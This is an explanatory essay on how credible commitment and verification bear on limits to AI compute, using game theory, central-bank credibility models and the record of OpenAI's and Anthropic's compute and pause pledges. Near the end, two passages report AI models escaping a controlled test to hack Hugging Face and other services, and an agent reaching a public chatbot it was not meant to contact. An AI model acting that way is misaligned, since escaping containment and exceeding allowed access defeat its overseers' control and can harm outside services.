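# Credible commitment and verification in limits on AI computing power

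## What is a compute restriction, and who has to believe in it?

A compute restriction is a rule that limits how much computing power a company or state may use to build or run artificial intelligence (AI). The industry calls this computing power "compute". The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes compute as specialised chips, data centres and the power needed to train AI models and run them for customers.

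People inside the companies that buy the chips are now calling for a way to limit AI development. Shivam reported in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories, who include Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, want the option of slowing down but are not asking for a halt today. They worry that AI systems may soon do most of the research that produces the next AI systems, and that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it.

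A company that cuts its compute immediately becomes less competitive. In return, it gets promises about what its rivals, inspectors and government will do later. If its managers doubt those promises, they will cut less than they claim or not cut at all.

### Counting compute

Lawyers and engineers use "compute" to mean either hardware or the amount of calculation it performs for a task, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The unit for the amount is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. Pistillo and colleagues compare total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second would be the car's speed.

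The H100, which the American chip designer Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the precision usual in AI training. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed in practice, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 about 70 million hours, or 100,000 H100s about a month.

Chip-hours can only be added together if the chips are alike, and they rarely are. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, therefore uses a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, in which a chip with twice an H100's performance counts as two. This conversion is rough because, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, the same chips can perform very differently in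 different set-ups. The paper's example is a 2025 Nvidia design that, unlike older clusters, divides a model's work between specialised groups of chips.

Companies use this computing power for three main activities. Training is the long computation that produces a new model. Research experiments are smaller runs in which staff try out algorithms and data before they commit to a big run. Serving customers means running a finished model to answer requests, which engineers call inference. Larsen and Dean's main distinction is instead between "capabilities" compute, which is anything that helps make AI systems more capable, and everything else. Capabilities compute includes training, most experiments, and the company's own coding agents when they work on the next model. Even customer conversations count if the company later trains on them. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition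 and that there are many edge cases. The same chip can also serve customers in the morning and train a model in the afternoon, so an inspector who counts racks learns how much compute exists but very little about what it is used for.

Compute is easier to limit than the other ingredients of AI. An employee can take a good idea to another company, and data can be copied at almost no cost. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists five useful properties of compute: advanced AI requires it, large installations are hard to hide, a government can withhold it, anyone can measure it, and few companies control it. One manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Chip design is nearly as concentrated. Nvidia's chips supply more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity and those of Google and Amazon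 most of the rest, according to *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug.

Compute is only a proxy for what people fear. Better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given capability, so a fixed limit permits more capable systems over time. A limit also binds nobody until someone decides which computation counts toward it, and Casper (2025) warns that compute thresholds are practical only with clear accounting standards.

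### Four kinds of limit

Proposals and existing rules fall into four groups.

- A ceiling on a single training run: no developer may train a model with more than, say, 10^25 FLOP.
- A limit on chips held outside supervision: anyone may own a few dozen H100-equivalents, but a larger collection must stand in a registered data centre that inspectors can enter.
- A ceiling on the share of compute spent on capabilities: Larsen and Dean would start in January 2027 with a cap of 15% for each company.
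- A limit that one state places on another's access: the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.

The thresholds in existing law impose duties on developers without capping the compute they may use. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer who passes 10^25 FLOP takes on extra duties but may continue training. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26 in much the same way, as a trigger for reporting. Pistillo and colleagues think a threshold should only pick out models that deserve a closer look.

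The four also differ in whose cooperation they need. An export control, to the extent that it works, works against the will of the country it targets. A ceiling on capabilities compute depends most on the cooperation of the company it binds, because that company owns the chips, assigns the jobs and keeps the records. The ceiling would also leave the company in business. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes "pacing" similarly, as a shift of resources from risky automated research to uses such as serving customers, but the shift would start only when the research passes a danger threshold.

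### Two companies at 64%

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, each have one million H100-equivalents and agree to cut the share of compute they spend on capabilities from 64% to 20%. The percentages come from a sample disclosure that Larsen and Dean made up to illustrate their proposal. In that disclosure, most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%.

The 64% starting point is realistic. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The match with 64% is loose because these are shares of spending rather than chip-hours, and some internal use has nothing to do with capabilities.

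For A, the cut means moving 440,000 chips to other work and keeping 200,000 on capabilities. But because the limit is a share of A's fleet, the amount of compute it allows grows with the fleet. Bug estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If A's fleet grew at that rate, 20% of it would be 660,000 H100-equivalents after twelve months, slightly more than A had on capabilities before the deal.

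Now suppose neither company can see into the other's data centres. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for each company, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B keeps to 20% | B secretly stays at 64% |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to 20%** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A secretly stays at 64%** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If B keeps its word, A does better by cheating (4 against 3) because it pulls ahead. If B cheats, A still does better by cheating (2 against 1) because it keeps up. B reasons the same way, so both stay at 64% and end with 2, though each would have got 3 if both had kept their word. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

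The ranking assumes that both companies prefer a slow race to a fast one, and that each would rather win alone than slow down together. Without the first preference, they have no deal to make. The researchers' statement suggests that many people inside the companies hold it, although staff signatures do not bind a board. Opinions could differ on the second. Suppose A fears the technology enough to swap the two top ranks, so that mutual restraint is worth 4 and cheating on an honest rival is worth 3. Then A wants to keep its word whenever it trusts B to do the same. If we treat the ranks as amounts, A complies when it puts the chance of B's honesty above one half. A therefore mostly needs evidence about B, whereas a company with the rankings in the table needs a reason not to cheat an honest rival.

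Being able to observe the other side's data centres helps in both cases. If A can tell within weeks that B has gone back to 64%, A can do the same, and B's payoff soon falls from 4 to 2.

Verification means collecting and judging evidence that a party is keeping to a rule. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) considers how to verify a company's regular statement of how it divided its compute among uses. An outside auditor checks this statement, called a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), for correctness and completeness. Suppose B reports a million chips with 20% of their time spent on capabilities. To check correctness, the auditor has to confirm that those chips did what B reported. To check completeness, the auditor has to establish that B has no other chips, perhaps in an unlisted building or rented abroad. B could pass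 the correctness check while training its next model on chips it didn't report.

Complete monitoring of chips matters even for rules that don't mention compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* floats a rule under which companies would have to wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model's training ended before using it for AI research. Lifland points out that a company could break such a rule by running the newer model on unmonitored chips.

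Enforcement is whatever stops or punishes a violation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) compares the parts of a compute regime to taxation. The tax code is the rule, the audit is verification, and enforcement includes both the tax an employer withholds from wages and the back taxes the state collects later. For chips, withholding would correspond to a licence or a built-in limit that blocks a forbidden run before it starts, and back taxes would correspond to a fine or a seizure.

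A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the promiser will want to keep it, or will have no choice, when the time comes. Verification and enforcement can make a promise credible, and so can anything else that removes the promiser's reason to cheat.

### What each side must believe

For A to stay at 20%, its managers have to believe that the same rule binds B and inspectors watch B as closely as A, that those inspectors will not leak A's secrets, that violators will be punished, and that nobody will change the rule to A's disadvantage once A has complied.

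People in the industry most often voice doubt about rivals. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in support of the statement, "No individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees a similar view in the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. On this reading, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but considers the rest of a slowdown useless unless the whole industry joins. *The problem with slowing down AI*, an AP news report from September 2026, also lists the White House's wish to stay ahead of China as an obstacle.

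The fear that China would catch up during an American slowdown may be overdone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers trail American ones by six or seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 if they could not follow American work so closely. A slower leader gives its followers less to copy, so a slowdown would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This projection is untested, because there has been no deliberate American slowdown. If it is roughly right, American companies need assurance about each other more urgently than about their Chinese rivals.

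Monitoring computing power can expose information that companies and states want to keep secret. The records that Larsen and Dean want companies to keep would show who ran each job, when, on which model and with what data. A competitor who obtained them could reconstruct much of a company's research plan. The problem is worse between states, because even the location or size of a data centre may reveal something of military value. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. A company that expects leaks will resist inspection even if it is obeying the limits, and its rival cannot tell whether it fears leaks or is breaking the limits.

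Each side must believe that violations by either side will be punished. A must expect B to be punished for cheating, or A's restraint looks foolish. A must also expect to be punished for its own cheating, and B must know that A expects this. In the table, a penalty of more than one point reverses both of A's comparisons if it is likely enough. Al Ramiah and colleagues observe that people ignore rules that aren't enforced, and that enforcement without verification encourages them to cheat in secret. Two states that sign a compute agreement face the same questions as A and B, except that there is no court above them to impose the penalty.

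A compute rule may also be short-lived. President Biden's October 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. But a rule that nobody could ever change would also be bad, because algorithms improve so quickly. The EU's law lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote of Parliament, which is sensible but leaves developers unsure how the Commission will use that power. Economists call one version of this problem time inconsistency, where a policy that was best to announce may no longer be best to carry out once others have relied on it.

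If a company doubted that a compute cap would last, its purchases would show it. Anthropic has signed deals for roughly $800 billion of computing capacity, by Tom's Hardware's count. Some run into the 2030s, and Anthropic cannot easily leave many of them. A company that buys on that scale and expects a cap to lapse in two years has a strong reason to keep ordering chips to use after the cap ends, and its rivals can see those orders.

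## Why are promises of restraint disbelieved, and what makes one credible?

A company that orders chips for the years after a cap takes effect is betting that the government will relent. It may be right even if the government was sincere when it announced the cap. Since the 1970s, economists have studied why sincere promises fail, mostly using central banks and inflation as their example.

### When the best plan stops being the best

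*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can do badly by choosing the best available action at every moment. People act on what they expect the government to do later. Once they have acted, the government no longer has any reason to consider how their expectations of its choice influenced them.

A government's promise not to protect houses on a flood plain is hard to believe. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and people would stay away if they believed that no levee would ever come. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. Builders who foresee this build anyway, and army engineers then put up the levees. Patents pose the same problem. Before an invention exists, the government wants to promise the inventor a monopoly, but afterwards everyone else would be better off copying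 it freely.

The general argument needs only two periods, with government policies p₁ and p₂ and public decisions x₁ and x₂. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends partly on the p₂ they expect. A planner who fixes both policies at the start considers p₂'s direct effect in the second period and the effect of expecting p₂ on x₁. A planner who waits until the second period to choose p₂ takes x₁ as given and considers only the direct effect. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each choice is the best one given everything already done, with later choices made the same way. The consistent policy is optimal only if p₂ has no effect on x₁ or if a change in x₁ would not affect anyone's welfare.

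The commitment problem doesn't require anyone to be foolish or selfish. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society of identical households. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the Nobel Prize (2004) gave tax rates and monetary policy as examples of decisions where it occurs.

With a compute cap, data centres would take the place of the houses. Suppose a government announces in 2026 that a cap will take effect in 2028. If companies expect the government to relent rather than leave billions of dollars of new chips idle, they will buy the chips, and in 2028 the government will be under pressure to relent. Companies could use some of the chips to serve customers instead, which would ease that pressure as long as customers want the capacity.

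### Inflation as a worked example

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, turned the argument into a small model. The public first forms an expectation of inflation, πᵉ, and writes it into wages and loans. The central bank then chooses actual inflation, π. Its loss, which it wants to keep low, is

½π² − b(π − πᵉ).

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation, which raises employment for a while and shrinks the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon put the American public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so one percentage point of surprise inflation would have saved the government about $10 billion, roughly what it earned in a year from creating money. The number b, set to 4 here, measures how valuable a surprise is.

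If the bank has made no promise, or none that people believe, it takes expected inflation, πᵉ, as given. Raising inflation slightly adds harm at a rate of π and benefit at a rate of 4, so the bank stops at π = 4. The public can work this out too, so it expects 4. Because inflation then matches expectations, the bank gains nothing from it and is left with a loss of ½ × 4² = 8. Economists call this outcome discretion.

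A bank that could bind itself to zero inflation would have a loss of 0. But once people expect zero inflation, the bank can reduce its loss to 8 − 16 = −8 by choosing inflation of 4.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody believes a promise | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The bank promises zero and keeps its word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bank promises zero and breaks its word | 0 | 4 | −8 |

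People who understand the table will stop expecting zero, so the bank cannot get the outcome in the last row for long. Because the bank is tempted to try for that outcome, it cannot get the one in the middle row either.

### How strict a promise can reputation support?

A central bank sets policy repeatedly, so breaking a promise may hurt it later. Barro and Gordon assume a simple penalty in which people expect inflation of 4 for one period after a surprise, then trust the bank again. The bank gives the next period a weight of δ, so at δ = 0.9 a loss next period counts 90% as much as the same loss today.

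If the bank breaks its promise of zero, it gains 8 now and loses 8 one period later, a loss it values now at 8δ. Since δ is below 1, the gain is larger than the loss, so the bank breaks the promise, and people who can work this out never believe it.

Now let the bank promise some higher inflation rate, R. Keeping the promise gives a loss of ½R². Breaking it by choosing 4 gives 8 − 4(4 − R). The difference, which is the gain from cheating, simplifies to ½(4 − R)². The cost of cheating is a period at the discretionary loss of 8 where the bank could have had ½R², so it comes to δ(8 − ½R²), or ½δ(4 − R)(4 + R). The bank keeps its word if the gain is no larger than the cost:

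½(4 − R)² ≤ ½δ(4 − R)(4 + R).

Dividing both sides by ½(4 − R) gives 4 − R ≤ δ(4 + R), so R must be at least 4(1 − δ)/(1 + δ). For any b, the lowest believable inflation is b(1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

The lowest inflation a bank can credibly promise is therefore 0.21 if it is patient (δ = 0.9) and 1.33 if it is impatient (δ = 0.5). The losses at those rates are 0.02 and 0.89, far below the loss of 8 under discretion. The impatient bank does better to announce 1.33 than zero, because nobody would believe zero and inflation would be 4.

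The strictest limit that people believe will last can thus be looser than the ideal limit, and announcing the ideal one can make things worse. For example, a 20% ceiling on capabilities compute that everyone expects to last may restrain companies more than a 10% ceiling that everyone expects to collapse.

How well reputation backs a promise depends heavily on patience. Barro and Gordon expect δ, the weight placed on the future, to fall in wartime and inflation to rise as a result. A company that thinks the next year of research will decide the race is in a similar position, so its reputation does little to make its promises credible.

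The speed of detection also matters, because a "period" in the model is how long the cheat enjoys the results. If δ is 0.5 over a year, it is about 0.94 over a month. If the cheating and the distrust each last a month instead of a year, the sustainable inflation rate falls from 1.33 to 0.12. Governments publish inflation figures every month, but a secret training run might stay hidden for much longer, so the same concern for reputation would support a looser limit on compute.

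Longer distrust also makes promises more credible. If people withhold their trust for two periods, a bank with δ = 0.9 that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 8 but loses 8 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 13.7, so the promise becomes believable. At δ = 0.5, even permanent distrust causes a loss of only 8, which is just enough. Barro and Gordon found that more punishment never hurts in their basic model, because a bank that fears punishment keeps its promise and is never punished. If inflation depends partly on luck, however, the public will sometimes punish an innocent bank, and very long punishments become harmful. Barro and Gordon had no satisfactory way to predict how long people would stay distrustful.

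The same arithmetic applies to companies A and B, which agreed to cut capabilities compute to 20%. If we treat their ranks as point values, A gains one point by cheating an honest rival (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later period in which both cheat (2 instead of 3). One period of retaliation is never enough to deter A, but permanent retaliation is enough if δ is at least 0.5.

### When nobody knows who is promising

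Backus and Driffill's *Inflation and Reputation* drops the assumption, used so far, that the public knows exactly what the central bank wants. Suppose a new government is either tough, and will always choose zero inflation, or soft, and will choose 4. People think the two are equally likely, so they expect 2. If the government turns out to be tough, inflation is two points lower than people assumed in their contracts, and with b = 4 the loss is 4 × 2 = 8. In this example, an honest promise that people half believe leads to the same loss as no promise. Such doubt helps explain the paper's finding that attempts to lower inflation may cause a recession.

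A soft government has good reason to imitate a tough one for a while. Each period of low inflation makes people more confident that the government is tough, so they expect less inflation, which increases the government's gain from an eventual surprise. Backus and Driffill's companion paper, *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime* (1985), models a government and a public that each learn about the other until behaviour resolves the uncertainty. A good record is therefore weak evidence if it was easy to earn. If a company keeps to a cap while its customers want all its chips anyway, its compliance is little evidence of what it would do on the eve of a breakthrough.

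Some economists concluded from models like these that reputation makes legal limits on money growth unnecessary. Rogoff (1986) examined that conclusion critically in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, and elsewhere he called reputation fragile. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, he explains that the models usually allow many outcomes, including one in which the public never starts to trust the government, even if the government behaves well.

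### Giving the decision to someone else

A government that doesn't trust its future decisions can delegate them to someone stricter. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If she weights its harm four times as heavily as society does, she chooses inflation of 1, and society's loss falls from 8 to ½.

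A strict banker responds too little in emergencies. Suppose b averages 4 but a war raises it to 12. Under Barro and Gordon's formula, the best rule society could have committed to in advance sets inflation at the current b minus the average b, which is 8. The strict banker would choose 3. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

Patience also matters in a central banker, because a stricter promise is believable from someone who puts more weight on the future (a higher δ). Rogoff suggested long terms of office as a way to get this patience. Critics objected that the public can never be sure what a banker really wants. Rogoff replied that a candidate's career, friends and past statements give some evidence, as they do for a politician.

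Carl Walsh proposed in 1995 to change the banker's pay rather than her preferences. Under his contract, she loses a fixed amount for every point of inflation. In the example, a penalty of 4 per point cancels the usual benefit of surprise, so she chooses zero. When war raises b to 12, she chooses 12 − 4 = 8, as the ideal rule requires. Svensson, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, "Conservative" Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found that a suitably low inflation target can have the same effect. A banker who is told to aim for −4, but is always tempted to go four points higher, ends up at zero. The contract's weakness is that somebody has to dock the banker's pay, and that is usually the government that wanted the surprise.

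In 1992, Susanne Lohmann proposed an escape clause that keeps the strict banker but lets the government overrule her at a cost. In the example, the government would gain 4.5 from overruling her in normal times and 40.5 in the war. If overruling her costs 20, the government would do so only in the war. She can foresee this, so in the war she will give way just far enough to avoid being overruled.

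Escape clauses are hard to write. Rogoff warns that governments will abuse a vague clause, while a detailed one may be too complicated for outsiders to monitor. Even a clause for wartime needs a definition of war. A compute cap with an exception for national emergencies would face the same problem, especially if the government that declares the emergency also wants the compute.

Exceptions also have to run in both directions. When b, the benefit of surprise inflation, falls to 2, Barro and Gordon's ideal rule calls for inflation of −2, which is itself harmful. But if a bank makes only upward exceptions, people come to expect more inflation on average, and the bank then benefits less from the exceptions it needs. By analogy, a cap that loosens in emergencies would have to be tighter in quiet years, or companies would plan for the looser average.

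### Can the government take the power back?

All of these arrangements depend on the government leaving them in place. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, objected that contracts with a central bank "merely relocate" the temptation to break promises. The government can waive the banker's fine, and parliament can rewrite the bank's charter. Rogoff describes a more radical version of the objection, in which the central bank has no real independence because the government overrules it whenever the two truly disagree.

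The usual reply is that taking the power back is slow, public and politically damaging. In the example, a government gains only 4.5 by overruling the strict banker in normal times, so any political harm greater than that protects her. Delay also protects her, because a surprise works only until people adjust their expectations, and they can start adjusting as soon as they see a repeal bill. Rogoff notes that American legislation has to pass through hearings and debate, and that those who would lose from inflation, such as lenders, have reason to drag these out. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress might legislate the rules of monetary and fiscal policy, with a two-year wait before any change took effect. They also wanted the rules to be simple, so that anyone could see a breach.

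This reply seems right to me only where the obstacles are real.

Rogoff concedes that there is no good theory of them yet. If a legislature were unanimous, no member would be willing to stall. A limit that rests on an executive order has even less protection, as President Trump showed when he revoked the 2023 reporting threshold.

McCallum also doubted that the original problem is as bad as it appears in the models. A central bank that understands the first row of the table could choose not to create surprise inflation, even if nothing bound it. That is possible, but outsiders would still have to work out whether their central bank was of this kind.

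### Hostages and burnt bridges

A promiser can also give up its means of backing out. Thomas Schelling's classic example is an army that burns the bridge behind it, so the enemy knows it cannot retreat. Oliver Williamson studied the commercial version, where a firm gives its partner a "hostage", something valuable that the firm loses if it breaks the deal. A central bank that had to forfeit a deposit worth more than 8 for any inflation above zero would keep its promise even if it cared nothing about the future.

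Such devices work badly when circumstances change, because the army may later have a good reason to retreat. The holder of a hostage may also invent a breach in order to keep it. Governments foresee these problems, so the losses from backing out that make a promise believable also make them reluctant to give it. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identify these losses as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong commitments.

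AI companies have already made some commitments that are hard to reverse, but these work against a cap on computing power. Anthropic's long contracts for computing capacity, for example, commit it to having the chips. To secure a promise of restraint, a hostage (something the company forfeits if it breaks the promise) would have to be worth more to the company than using those chips for research.

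### A speed limit that needs no promise

The remedies so far try to hold a government to a plan it will later want to abandon. Another approach is to look for a plan it will still want to follow. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator and a company that is scaling up a technology such as AI. At the start, nobody knows whether the technology is good or bad. As its scale increases, society gains more if it is good and loses more if it is bad. The company can hold the scale steady or raise it, but can never lower it.

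A company and its regulator can both learn about a technology by scaling it up or by waiting. Scaling up produces evidence but risks entrenching a dangerous technology. Waiting can also produce evidence, for instance when a side effect takes years to appear, but it delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes part of the harm. The regulator can tax or forbid any path of scaling, but it does not know what the company has learned or exactly how much risk the company is willing to take.

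Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator caps how far the company can scale the technology in each period. The cap is the level the regulator would choose if it were in control and had only its own information. The company pays nothing at or below the cap and faces an infinite penalty above it. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. For example, it might let the largest permitted system double in size each year while tests go well, and hold it steady after a worrying result.

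Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem concerns the worst case. No other scheme of taxes and bans guarantees the regulator a better result across all the ways the company might learn and all the degrees of risk-seeking the model allows. This is partly because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator can do no better than the path it would have chosen itself. The harder part of the proof shows that when the company uses its private knowledge to go slower than the cap, the regulator is never worse off on average than under direct control. If a company that likes risk more than society does still goes slower than the cap, it has probably seen a reason for caution that society would share.

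According to the second theorem, which is proved for a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent scheme with this guarantee. Time-consistent here means that the regulator can never, whatever has happened before, switch to a scheme that is at least as good for every possible kind of company and better for some. This differs somewhat from Kydland and Prescott, whose test is whether each choice is the best one at the time, but it addresses the same worry. The cap at every date is the one the regulator would set if it started afresh with what it then knew, so the regulator does not need to bind itself.

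A permanent cap at a fixed number of FLOP would usually fail this test. If favorable evidence about the technology accumulated, the regulator would want to raise the cap, and companies that foresaw this would buy chips in advance. An adaptive cap makes loosening part of the rule. In an extension, Koh and Sanguanmoo allow the technology to become safer over time, as it might if safety research succeeds, and both results still hold.

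The model leaves out much of what makes a compute cap hard to believe. Its regulator sees the company's path exactly, so the company can't hide chips or file false reports. The penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite, whereas a real fine is finite and a government may back down before collecting it. The regulator's aims also never change, so no election or lobbying campaign can install a regulator that wants a faster race. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that where to set the limits, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them are open questions.

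The regulator also has no rival. Two states that each set their own speed limit would watch each other as well as the evidence. If one raised its limit, the other might want to follow without having learned anything new about the technology, and each would again need a reason to believe the other's promise.

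## Have AI companies kept their promises about compute and pauses?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made public promises about how they would use their computing power or when they would stop training. None of these promises capped the total compute a company could use to advance AI capabilities, but they are the closest thing to a track record. Each company kept the records on its own promises.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

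In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two versions of OpenAI's compute pledge. Near the top, OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it wrote that it was dedicating the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

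The longer version is looser. It doesn't divide the compute among the four years, and it commits the compute to a problem rather than to the team, which leaves open how much the team would get. OpenAI also said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company toward the pledge.

The words "secured to date" also meant that the pledge would shrink as a share of OpenAI's computing power as the company added chips. Suppose the pledge covered a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in July 2023, and OpenAI's fleet then grew about 3.3 times a year, which is Bug's estimate for the whole world. Those chips would have been 6% of the fleet after one year and less than 2% after two.

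In May 2024, after ten months, OpenAI disbanded the team to which it had promised 20% of its computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to 20%. Its compute came out of the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. According to one source, nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of it in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

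The New Yorker later reported that the team got 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. If that means 1–2% of the whole fleet, it is far less than OpenAI promised even on the generous reading, because at the growth rate above, a fifth of the July 2023 chips would still have been about 7% of the fleet when the team closed.

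OpenAI could have argued that it had not broken its pledge, because three years remained and other teams' work might have counted toward it. This would have been hard to refute because there was no agreed way to count.

The public learned about the shortfall only because insiders talked. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared for their jobs or shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never used this clause and was changing the paperwork.

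The pledge came with no auditor and no penalty, but breaking it still had consequences for OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote publicly that his team had struggled for compute. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left in recent months, though some may not have left over compute.

### Anthropic rewrites its pause pledge

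Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company thinks its models need as they become more capable. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a former promise in the policy to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

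Anthropic's stated reason was that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them. Pausing while others continue is company A's worst outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

Anthropic changed the policy openly, which is better than breaking it in secret, but anyone who had relied on the old pledge could no longer count on it. The pledge was easy to make in 2023, when models were weak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because safety researchers could have learned too little from those models. By 2026 the pledge could have forced an expensive stop, and Anthropic no longer wanted to be bound by it. This fits the problem Kydland and Prescott described, in which a policy that seems best when it is announced no longer seems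 best when the time comes to follow it.

The new condition is odd because it requires a pause only when a company has a large lead, which is when it loses little by pausing. Amodei himself says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may never have to pause under it. But as with the impatient central bank, a weak promise that a company would keep may be worth more than a strong one that it would drop under pressure.

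It is hard to find any price that Anthropic paid for the change. Nine months later it completed the largest share sale on record.

### OpenAI stops and restarts

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune (2026) reported the following month that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in response.

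OpenAI gave its own account of the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The pause applied to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and reward, and only to OpenAI's "latest models intended for deployment". OpenAI added that its "largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold" while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as intended. Smaller training runs continued. In the post, OpenAI did not say how much compute the pause had freed or where that compute had gone.

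An outsider could not even have checked the two weeks. OpenAI would not answer questions about when the slowdown had begun or when it would end, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which relays a Guardian report. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The August post had named no outside body that had to agree that the evidence of alignment was good enough.

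OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent contacted a public chatbot during a training task that it was not supposed to reach. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. According to AP, OpenAI would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which again left the decision to OpenAI.

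Some of the resources involved are known, although the figures come from OpenAI. It estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

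OpenAI may not be entirely free to decide when to resume training and testing. State attorneys general obtained safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, argues that these commitments cover the decisions OpenAI made around the Hugging Face attack, including how soon to restart. The campaign does not describe any court testing this interpretation.

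### Anthropic waits until January

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would start pretraining its next frontier model in January 2027 instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an AP article, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

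Amodei (2026) announced Anthropic's measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describing them as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". He does not call them a pause, and in the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz objected on his blog, thezvi, that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would notice in time.

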